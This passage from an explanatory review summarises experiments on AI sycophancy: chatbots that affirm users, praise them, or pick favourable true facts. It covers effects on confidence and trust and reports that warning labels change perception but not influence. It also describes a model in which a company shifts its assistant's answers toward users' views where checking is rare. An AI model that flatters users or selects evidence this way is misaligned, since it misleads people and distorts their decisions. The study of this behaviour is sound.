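The model also predicts that users who underestimate sycophancy will converge less. Conlon and Schwardmann see support for this in their results for the typical chatbot, which narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by only 0.07 among the rest. Regular users may have learned to correct for the sycophancy. But regular users also found the chats more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight, which would also narrow the gap. The results for the more sycophantic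 chatbot fit this second explanation better. If regular users were better at subtracting the shift, their choices should have converged more than other users' with that chatbot too, by about the same margin. Instead, the gap hardly changed in either group. The formula gives that result for any weight when the two parts of the bracket cancel out, as they do in the last row of the table.

### The assumption that divides the models

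The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about what users believe. The user in Batista and Griffiths's model and the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model both think the chatbot's evidence is an unbiased sample, so the chatbot's selection of evidence misleads them. The user in Conlon and Schwardmann's model knows the chatbot's average bias and corrects for it.

They also differ in whether the user can correct for them. A user who knows that an assistant has added £500 to an estimate can subtract it to get the original number. But when an assistant picks three favourable facts out of twenty, the user can't work out the other seventeen. The man can realise that the three facts are weak evidence and stay at 0.60, but he still won't know that the station is about to close for building work.

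Real people probably fall somewhere between these users. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research by Oktar and colleagues in which a Bayesian model that takes account of an adviser's motives best described how people weigh advice. It also cites work by Fang and colleagues suggesting that a speaker who anticipates how listeners will interpret a message can exploit a gap in this vigilance about motives.

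Users may also find it hard to learn how far an assistant shifts its answers towards what they already think, because the shift may be larger on some topics than others. Cheng and Reshidi's model gives one reason for this variation. In the model, a company wants its assistant to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones it advertises, and users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Checking tends to expose an assistant that is less accurate on a topic than advertised, so the company gains by moving some answers on that topic towards users' existing views. If users checked every answer equally often, the company would do better to exaggerate how far its answers differ from those views, because bold answers suggest good information. Someone who has learned how much to discount an assistant's opinion of recipes could therefore still misjudge its opinion of a commercial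 lease.

### Careful readers and selected facts

The peripheral route can produce a more accurate response than the central route. Suppose a man reads only "You should open the café", knows that his assistant approves of most bad plans, and raises his confidence from 0.60 to 0.66. He has responded correctly without considering a single reason, because a bare verdict can be good evidence, as the single-route theory holds. Another man might study three true facts, judge correctly how much each one matters, and raise his confidence to 0.84. If the assistant chose those three from twenty, he is badly overconfident, even though he did all the thinking that the central route requires.

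An argument-quality test would not reveal his mistake, because it can't detect missing reasons. To avoid being misled, he would have to consider how the assistant chose its facts, for instance by asking what it would have told him if he had been leaning towards keeping his job. The naive and informed users in Chandra and colleagues' simulations both handle the evidence they receive without error, but only the informed users consider how it was chosen.

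Users also find it harder to stay suspicious when everything the assistant says is true. Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot restricted to true facts misled informed users more often than one that could make facts up. They suggest that selecting true facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for the user to notice.

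## Experiments that vary tone, praise and the named source

Users rarely find out how an assistant chose its facts, but they notice a friendly greeting or a compliment, and a company could remove either without changing the rest of the reply. Cheng and colleagues tested a friendly tone and concluded that changes of style are unlikely to work. Their data support that conclusion for one kind of tone and one outcome, how right people think they are. The experiment provides much less evidence about praise, and it suggests that tone does affect how much people trust an assistant.

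### The same verdict in two tones

The researchers took four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each one, readers had ruled against the writer but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. In one dispute, the writer shared news of a pregnancy at a family Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. The sister-in-law found out and cried for the rest of the holiday.

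In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they were the writer of one of these posts and read one of four replies. GPT-4o's original answer served as the affirming, machine-like reply. The researchers had the model rewrite it as a disapproving reply, using the arguments of a human commenter, and then rewrite both in the tone of a close friend. In the pregnancy dispute, the replies gave their verdicts like this:

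| | Machine-like tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | "You're not in the wrong." | "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." |
| Disapproving | "You are in the wrong." | "Honestly, I do think you were in the wrong this time around." |

Participants then rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and what they thought of the AI. The regression results in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues show how much higher or lower the ratings were after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one. Most scales ran from 1 to 7, but the trust scales ran from 0 to 7.

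| Outcome | Effect of affirmation, machine-like tone | Effect of affirmation, warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.22 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.26 |

Affirmation made people feel about two points more in the right, whatever its tone. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after an affirming one. The figures here predate a correction that *Science* published in April 2026, after publishing the final paper in March.

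### How large an effect of tone is still possible

Tone made no statistically significant difference to either of the first two outcomes, but it could still have had an effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide what size of effect would be too small to matter, then check that their results rule out anything larger. Cheng's group did not report such a test, but their confidence intervals allow a rough one.

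The best estimate is that making a warm, affirming assistant sound like a machine would increase the effect of its affirmation on people's sense of being right by 0.07 points, which is practically no change. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.38 points to an increase of 0.51. Even a reduction of 0.38 points would remove less than a fifth of the effect, so the researchers' conclusion is well supported on this outcome.

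It is less secure for making amends. The machine-like tone would weaken the effect of affirmation by 0.21 points on the best estimate, but the interval extends to 0.65, about two-fifths of the effect in the warm tone. A company could reasonably consider a reduction of that size worthwhile.

In the political experiments, an agreeing chatbot raised extremity by the equivalent of about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The tone experiment could also easily have missed an effect that small, because a friendly tone could have changed how right people felt by that much without the difference reaching statistical significance.

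The rewriting changed more than the tone. The warm version of the affirming reply added "definitely", which should have made affirmation more effective. The warm version of the disapproving reply softened its criticism and ended by saying that the writer would handle things better next time, which should have narrowed the gap between the two replies. These effects would work against each other, so they may have cancelled out or together hidden a small effect of the friendly tone itself.

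Praise is a bigger gap in the evidence. The machine-like affirming reply told the writer that they had been "thoughtful" and should not feel guilty, so both affirming replies contained validation, and the experiment compared two ways of delivering it. The man who wants to open a café might read, "You should open the café. It takes courage to go after what you want." The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the assistant dropped the second sentence. The researchers also didn't vary how deferential the assistant sounded, or test friendliness and informality separately, so "stylistic modifications" is too broad a term for what they tested.

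The reasons also changed with the verdict. The affirming reply about the pregnancy said that sharing joyful news is natural, while the disapproving one said that six weeks was early and the brother's house was the wrong place. The study had no neutral reply for comparison either. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as implicit approval.

### Affirmation in live conversations

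In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were instructed to use the same polite, respectful and empathic tone. One treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Affirmation raised people's sense of being right by 1.03 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49 points.

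These effects are at most about half the size of those in the imagined disputes. People know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and may have settled views of them. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5, the models endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming chatbot had, so the chatbot did not exaggerate how commercial products behave.

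The finding that affirming replies mention the other person less comes from these live chats, where the affirming chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one reply in ten. But in the imagined pregnancy dispute, the affirming reply discussed the sister-in-law's loss and said it was normal for her to be upset. Affirmation had a larger effect in the imagined disputes, so leaving out the other person is unlikely to fully explain that effect.

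### When people think the adviser is human

The second experiment reused the machine-like replies. Of its 801 participants, some were told that the reply came from an AI and the others that it came from another person. Those who thought it came from a person rated the source's moral trustworthiness 1.09 points higher and their wish for its advice again 0.67 points higher. But the label made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Affirmation raised their sense of being right by about 1.5 points overall.

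People were about as ready to accept a flattering account of their behaviour from an adviser they trusted less as from one they trusted more. This suggests that the source did not work as a simple cue, since such a cue should have given the more trusted adviser more influence. The result fits the 1981 exam experiment, in which students with something at stake responded to the arguments and largely ignored who had made them. Unlike those students, however, the participants here only imagined that they had something at stake.

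The adviser's perceived objectivity seemed to matter more than whether it was human. Affirmation had a stronger effect on how right people felt and on their willingness to make amends when they saw the adviser as more objective. That would be sensible if the adviser really were objective, since agreement from a neutral adviser is better evidence than agreement from a flatterer. But the same effect would appear if perceived objectivity were a cue that made people stop checking.

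The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who is already sure they did nothing wrong may call an adviser objective because it agrees with them. A better test would tell a randomly chosen group of participants that an independent panel had checked the adviser for bias, then give everyone the same replies.

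People don't seem to consider an AI less neutral when it affirms them than when it disapproves. When participants wrote down their impressions of the AI, 7 per cent of those who received affirmation and 8 per cent of those who received disapproval described it as unbiased or objective without being asked. The man with the café plan may likewise think a machine has no reason to flatter him, and so treat its approval as an outside opinion.

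### Praise and changes of opinion

Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars came closer to testing praise, although their complimentary chatbot also wrote more informally. The average attitude did not change significantly, but participants had started on both sides of the question, so Sun and Wang also counted how many kept or strengthened their original position.

| Chatbot | Share who kept or strengthened their position |
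|---|---|
| Agreed with the user, neutral manner | 72.9% |
| Agreed with the user, complimentary manner | 67.9% |
| Stayed balanced, complimentary manner | 60.4% |
| Stayed balanced, neutral manner | 57.1% |

Reinforcement was more common when the chatbot agreed, with or without compliments. Compliments went with slightly less reinforcement when the chatbot agreed and slightly more when it stayed balanced. These differences are only suggestive, because each group had about 56 people, so a gap of five percentage points is about three people, and Sun and Wang did not report a significance test for them. The average change in attitude was, if anything, smaller with the agreeing chatbots.

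In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of the same model. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The baseline version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version supported users and criticised them only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version validated them even when that meant being less accurate. Two hundred people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

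People changed their ratings of the policies in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever version they used. Their confidence fell most often with the objective version, in 13.9 per cent of discussions, compared with 9.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic version, 7.0 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 3.6 per cent for the baseline. The difference between the objective version and the baseline was significant, but the overall test for confidence narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

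Adding agreement and validation to an ordinary assistant had no clear effect on people's opinions, while an assistant that judged their claims more strictly left some of them less sure. On one standard test, the ordinary assistant already took the user's stated side 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent for the objective version, so there may have been little room to make it more sycophantic. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed agreement and tone together, so either could have caused the loss of confidence.

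Praise can also accompany disagreement. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough on an 11-point scale. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model argued either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far, or had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to anyone.

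| Position assigned to the chatbot | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | Conversations in which it offered new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" | 98% |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" | 88% |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" | 73% |

The chatbot praised or enthusiastically validated people in at least 94 per cent of conversations in every group, so praise and validation can't explain why one position moved people more than twice as far as the other. The evidence the chatbot supplied is a more likely explanation, and the chatbot arguing "not far enough" was also more likely to address the reasons people had given for their views. But the better-supported position may have had better arguments available, or people may have felt it was more acceptable to express.

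Frantzi and colleagues also tested directly whether sycophancy was associated with changes of opinion. They counted a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's view and avoided any real challenge. A chatbot that disagreed could still meet this definition if it made its objections very soft. They found no association with changes of opinion, or with people becoming more extreme in their original direction.

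This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of it and could serve as a comparison. The estimate is uncertain by about half a point in each direction, which is more than the effect of the chatbot with no assigned position.

People who had sycophantic conversations felt better afterwards, thought the chatbot shared more of their views and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions had moved no further than other people's. When users say that a friendly assistant persuaded them, they may mostly be reporting how pleasant the conversation was.

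### Trust when agreement comes with warmth

In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, tone had its largest effects on what people thought of the AI. Affirmation raised moral trust by 0.61 points when the tone was machine-like, but didn't raise it when the tone was warm. Warmth increased moral trust in a disapproving reply by 0.41 points and slightly reduced it in an affirming one, by about 0.2. Affirmation also increased people's willingness to use the AI again by 0.83 points in the machine-like tone, but by only 0.26 in the warm one.

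The evidence for this pattern is modest. In the preprint, the difference between tones was significant for moral trust and only just significant for using the AI again. The *Science* version reports that only the moral-trust result remained significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, but its figures for that result are the same as the preprint's figures for using the AI again.

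Sun and Wang found much the same thing with a different topic and live conversations. They asked people how authentic the chatbot seemed, using questions such as whether it was pretending to please its users. They scored perceived authenticity on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more authentic.

| Manner | Chatbot agreed with the user | Chatbot stayed balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
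| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it paid compliments and more authentic when it was neutral. Sun and Wang conclude that this also changed how much people trusted it, but they rely on a statistical analysis linking authenticity to trust, neither of which they varied directly. People also hardly noticed the difference in manner, rating the chatbot that paid compliments 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Such a small difference reversing the effect of agreement is surprising, so the result needs repeating with more obvious compliments.

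Participants' comments suggest why it might happen. One man compared the agreeing, complimentary chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously, and 26 people who had used that version expressed similar doubts. Another man, whose chatbot had agreed with him neutrally, noticed the agreement but thought he had been making good points, not that the chatbot was programmed to agree. His explanation fits the self-validation hypothesis.

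Praise may therefore help a user detect flattery. By Bayes' rule, praise on top of agreement makes it more likely that the assistant would have approved of any plan, so its approval should count for less. If the man's assistant stopped calling him courageous but still approved of every café, he might have less reason to suspect flattery.

But people who trust an assistant less aren't necessarily less influenced by it. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the warm affirming reply earned no extra moral trust, yet it made people feel just as right as the machine-like one did. People also trusted the supposed AI less than the supposed human, but it influenced them about as much. Changing an assistant's tone could therefore change how much people trust it without changing how much its agreement affects their judgement.

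People can also trust an assistant less for disagreeing with them, even when it is more reliable. Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly press each version of their assistant to accept a false answer. The objective version ended up with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. In the policy discussions, however, people rated the objective version lower than the baseline on a five-point scale, by about half a point for trust and 0.8 points for respect. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline, which is consistent with ordinary products already being about as agreeable as people want.

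### Feeling understood and coming back

Most of these experiments compared agreement with disagreement or with a balanced discussion. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, took more care over the neutral comparison. Their neutral chatbot presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass by the model removed any remaining validating language. It had the same instructions about tone as the sycophantic chatbot, so the two differed in agreement and validation but not in the tone they were told to use.

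In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about situations in which a person might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than users of the neutral one.

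This suggests that some of the gap in other experiments comes from disagreement making people less sure. A separate experiment with 1,099 people is consistent with this. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at considering that person's perspective. Much of the two-point effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving replies. But blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, and a user may take a neutral discussion of their plan as permission to go ahead.

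Sycophancy had clearer effects on how people felt about the conversations. In a shorter experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making people feel valued and validated. The two chatbots did not differ significantly in how much useful information people thought they gave. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

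Feeling understood seems to affect where people go for advice. Participants still preferred to ask friends and family, but users of the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. In a statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for more than half of this difference, and increased certainty did not explain it. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent about as much time with other people.

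When 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than anyone else to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

Validation could influence decisions by leading people to consult the assistant more often, even if it doesn't make any single reply more convincing. If the man feels that the assistant understands him better than his partner does, he may also ask it about the lease, the menu and the bank loan, and each time he will see only the reasons it selects. The experiments so far can't measure this effect, because the researchers decided how many conversations each person had.

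## Warnings that the assistant flatters

If an assistant's agreement persuades people because the assistant seems objective, telling them that it flatters its users should make the agreement less persuasive. The assistant's verdicts and reasons can stay the same, so the warning changes only what people believe about the assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity but didn't vary it, so they couldn't tell whether it strengthened the effect of agreement or resulted from it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a warning.

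Suppose the man with the café plan sees a warning that his assistant tends to approve of whatever people propose. If he believes the warning, the assistant's advice to open the café should raise his confidence in the plan only to 0.66, by the earlier calculation, instead of the 0.87 that a more discerning assistant's approval would justify. If the warning doesn't change his confidence, he may not have believed it, or his confidence may never have depended on the assistant's neutrality. A researcher has to ask him about the assistant as well as the café to tell which explanation is right.

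### Three banners above the same chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, ran this test with 2,610 people. Each discussed a real dispute from their own life, such as one about excluding somebody, over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. A control group saw no warning, and each of the other three groups saw one of these banners above the chat throughout:

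- **AI only:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Flattery:** The chatbot is an AI that "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Flattery and harm:** The same warning, with a statement that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table shows how each group's ratings differed from the control group's, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | AI only | Flattery | Flattery and harm |
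|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| How right they had been | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
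| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Telling people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about flattery lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how they judged their own behaviour or made them more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence. They worry that warnings, which bills in California and New York have proposed for some chatbots, could give "a false sense of protection".

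### How strong the evidence is

The flattery-and-harm banner lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are so close in size that the experiment doesn't show that the banner affected one more than the other. There is better evidence that the banner affected perceived objectivity more than willingness to repair the conflict, which hardly changed.

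The banners also reduced perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, too little to test well how much objectivity matters to people's sense of being right. If each standard deviation of lost objectivity reduced that sense by half a standard deviation, the banners would have reduced it by only about 0.06 through this route. Ibrahim and colleagues had recruited enough people to detect only effects of about 0.15 or more.

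The researchers had decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if the 95 per cent confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For willingness to repair the conflict, the AI-only and flattery-and-harm banners counted as ineffective. The flattery banner narrowly did not, because its interval included improvements of up to 0.17. For people's sense of being right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a small but worthwhile benefit remains possible.

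A larger problem is that every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Without a group that used a neutral one, the researchers couldn't measure how much the agreement influenced people, or how much of that influence a warning removed. In another experiment described earlier, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who used a neutral one. If agreement had as little effect in this study, the warnings had almost no influence to reduce.

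A warning that lowered perceived objectivity further would make a better test. Suppose such a warning lowered it by 0.24 standard deviations but reduced attitude change by only 0.04. If objectivity mattered as much as in the example above, attitude change should have fallen by 0.12, so this result would suggest that the persuasive effect of agreement depends only slightly on the assistant seeming objective.

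Even then, a reduction of 0.04 could be a sizeable part of a small effect. In the first political experiment by Rathje and colleagues, an agreeing chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points on a hundred-point scale. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, and a reduction of 0.04 would remove more than a third of it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Warnings therefore seem to have limited effect when an assistant agrees with someone about politics, as well as when it takes their side in a private quarrel.

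Even without a warning, people's opinion of an assistant can fail to match its influence on them, as it did in the earlier comparison of human and AI advisers. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones, and revise them after feedback from one of the four assistants in their policy experiment. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between assistants, so users' ratings of an assistant may also be a poor guide to how well it helps them write.

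### A warning that reduced persuasion

One warning, tested in experiments where the AI argued against people's views, has worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. A control group got no warning. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their political views by arguing against their starting position. For people who had placed themselves between 40 and 60 on a hundred-point scale, the researchers chose the model's side at random.

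In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of fifteen topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. Among participants who also read which side the model would argue for, the reduction was 3.50 points, which was significant but only slightly larger.

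Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59 per cent). When they pooled the reductions in points instead, the average was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the 8.42 points by which unwarned people moved on average. These averages weight the topics differently, so they needn't give the same percentage, but the figure of "about half" depends partly on how the researchers combined the results.

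The 8.42 points may also overstate how much the AI persuaded people. Someone who happens to give an unusually high answer at first will tend to give a more moderate one later, even without a conversation. Because the AI usually argued against people's first answers, this drift would look like persuasion. If this drift accounted for part of the 8.42 points, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than it appears to have. The comparison between people with and without the warning is still fair, because both groups would drift in the same way.

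The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points on a hundred-point scale. Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general, while the banner experiment measured trust in the chatbot people had just used. This difference could explain why the banner experiment seemed to have the reverse result, in which trust fell but influence didn't. A person could decide that one chatbot was biased and still trust AI as much as before.

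The two sets of results may also be closer than "about half" and "no reliable change" imply. If attitudes in the political studies had a standard deviation of 25 points, a reduction of 2.06 points would be about 0.08 standard deviations, which is roughly how much the flattery warnings reduced people's sense of being right. The political studies could detect such a small effect partly because they recorded people's attitudes before and after the conversation. The banner experiment measured people's sense of being right only afterwards, so differences in how right they had felt beforehand made small effects harder to detect.

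### Why it is easier to resist an opponent

Orchinik and Rand based their warning on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist a message once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. Resisting is easy when the message is unwelcome. Someone who supports a higher minimum wage already wants to reject the case against it, and the warning gives them a good reason to do so. The man with the café plan would have to use the same warning against a conclusion he likes. This contrast fits Clark and Wegener's discrepancy motives model.

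People also need less knowledge to resist an AI that argues against them than one that agrees with them. An AI that argues against them leaves out the reasons for their own view, but they probably know those already, and a warning about one-sidedness can prompt them to remember. The reasons left out by an AI that agrees with them are the ones against their view, which may be new to them. The man could take the warning seriously, look for objections to the café and still not find out about the building work at the station.

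Political discussions could help show whether motive or knowledge matters more in resisting an assistant's agreement, because people have usually heard the other side's arguments. If people fail to resist only because they don't know the counter-arguments, a warning should work fairly well in politics. Marvel and Ju's negative result suggests that people also need to want to use the counter-arguments they know.

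The wording of the warnings might matter too. Orchinik and Rand warned people that the AI might select its information, whereas the banners in the conflict experiment mentioned only agreement and validation. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the warning about selected information to people whose chatbot agrees with them and people whose chatbot opposes them, on the same topics. If the warning reduced the chatbot's influence only on people it opposed, motive or knowledge would be the more likely explanation. If the warning reduced that influence about equally in both groups, the banners may have failed because they didn't mention selected information.

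### Why influence might survive a warning

People may trust the assistant less but still accept its reasons. The man can decide that his assistant is a flatterer without doubting that the shop is beside a station. If so, a warning should weaken "You should open the café" more when the assistant gives no reasons than when it gives reasons he can check. It should also weaken claims he has to take on trust, such as a forecast of the café's profits.

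A warning also can't supply what the assistant left out. In the banner experiment, the researchers told the chatbot not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it. With a similar chatbot, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies mentioned the other person less. Someone could therefore read the banner, believe it, and finish the conversation without considering an apology. If omissions are the problem, a reply that includes the other person's point of view should make people more willing to repair the conflict, even without a banner.

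Ibrahim and colleagues suggest instead that sycophancy may work through feelings that the warnings did not change. People who saw the flattery warnings felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no banner. If those feelings sustain the influence, removing the validation should reduce it even when the assistant gives the same verdict and reasons. The political experiments make this explanation less likely for opinions on public issues, because validation without facts had no detectable effect on how extreme those opinions were. The explanation is more plausible for how people judge their own conduct, because being told that your feelings make sense can sound like being told that you behaved well.

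In research on human flattery, Chan and Sengupta also found that flattery continued to influence people's behaviour even when they recognised it as insincere (*Insincere flattery actually works*, 2010). They explain this with *dual attitudes*: a person can keep an immediate favourable reaction alongside a more sceptical considered judgement. The man might rate his assistant as biased on a questionnaire and still feel pleased when it praises his courage.

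If dual attitudes explain the gap, warnings should change what people say about an assistant more than how they react to it without stopping to think. People who had read a warning might say, as they did in the banner experiment, that they were less likely to use the assistant again, but then return to it as often as people who had not read one. But this theory is about how people feel towards a flatterer, so it explains less directly why someone would still think they had been right in a quarrel, unless the pleasant reaction also affects how they see themselves.

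People may also believe a warning without applying it to themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the *third-person effect*, people's tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Rathje and colleagues, quoted by Hedrih, wrote of people's "blindness to sycophantic AI". But in the banner experiment, the question about objectivity concerned "this conversation", and warned users gave lower ratings, so some of them must have applied the warning to their own chatbot. They could still have thought that it would agree with anybody but happened to be right in their case.

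That belief should be harder to keep if people see what the assistant tells someone on the other side. The man could read its reply to his partner, who asked whether keeping the salary was wiser and was told that it was. If people ignore warnings because they think the warnings don't apply to them, reading that reply should lower his confidence more than any general warning. Orchinik and Rand's more specific warning did no better than the general one, but their participants could already see that the AI was arguing against them, a clue that a user whose assistant agrees with him doesn't have.

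Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning could backfire by making people think they understand how the system works. Other research has linked that belief to greater reliance on AI advice. If warnings do have this effect, people who read one should be more confident that they can spot bad advice, but no better at spotting it.

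## Need for cognition and careful thinking

A warning is meant to make people read an assistant's replies more critically, which people high in need for cognition may already do, because they think hard about most things. They should be harder to sway than others if the assistant's agreement persuades through surface cues, but they could be easier to sway if it persuades through the reasons it gives.

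### How psychologists measure it

The standard questionnaire for measuring need for cognition dates from 1982. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) describes how Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements about thinking and tested them on university teachers and assembly-line workers. They expected the teachers to enjoy thinking more, and kept the 34 statements that best distinguished the two groups. A later version with 18 statements gives almost the same scores as the long one (the two correlate at 0.95), and most researchers now use it or a shorter one.

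People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One statement describes preferring a difficult, important, intellectual task to a less important one that needs little thought. Another describes avoiding situations that require deep thinking, and agreeing with it lowers a person's score.

The questionnaire measures whether people like thinking, which is different from being good at it. To measure something closer to skill, psychologists often use the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. When Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues gave both tests to 299 people in Britain, the scores correlated at only 0.26. So the man with the café plan could enjoy thinking about it and still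 get the lease arithmetic wrong.

### The 1983 experiment

The two-route theory predicts that people high in need for cognition will respond more to the quality of arguments and less to cues such as a speaker's attractiveness. In 1983 Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris tested the prediction about argument quality. Students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the questionnaire read strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam at their university. They then rated the arguments and said how much the arguments had persuaded them.

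Both groups preferred the strong arguments, but the top third preferred them by more. The statistics reported in Ebersole (2016) imply that about 114 students took part. If equal numbers read each version, the top third rated the strong arguments about 3.3 standard deviations above the weak ones, and the bottom third about 1.5. So even the students who disliked thinking were quite sensitive to the quality of the arguments, though less so than the top third.

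The usual evidence for the second half of the prediction comes from advertising. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt, Petty and Cacioppo reported that people high in need for cognition based their opinion of a product more on its described features, while people low in it relied more on simple cues in the advertisement.

### Attempts to repeat it

In Many Labs 3, psychologists at about 20 sites retested ten published findings. They repeated the 1983 experiment with 2,365 students. Ebersole reports that the students again found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but that the size of this difference did not depend on their need for cognition.

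The next table compares this result with the original and with a later attempt. The third column shows how much of the variation in ratings the interaction between need for cognition and argument quality explains, after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. The last column uses rough conversions from the published statistics to show how much wider the gap in ratings between strong and weak arguments was for people high in need for cognition than for people low in it. "High" and "low" mean the top and bottom thirds in the 1983 row, and one standard deviation above and below average in the other two.

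| Study | People | Variation explained (95% interval) | Extra gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1983 | About 114 | 17% (6% to 29%) | 1.8 |
| Many Labs 3, 2016 | 2,365 | 0.005% (0% to 0.2%) | 0.03 |
| Follow-up, 2017 | 1,219, across two procedures | 2.4% (0.6% to 5.3%) | 0.6 |

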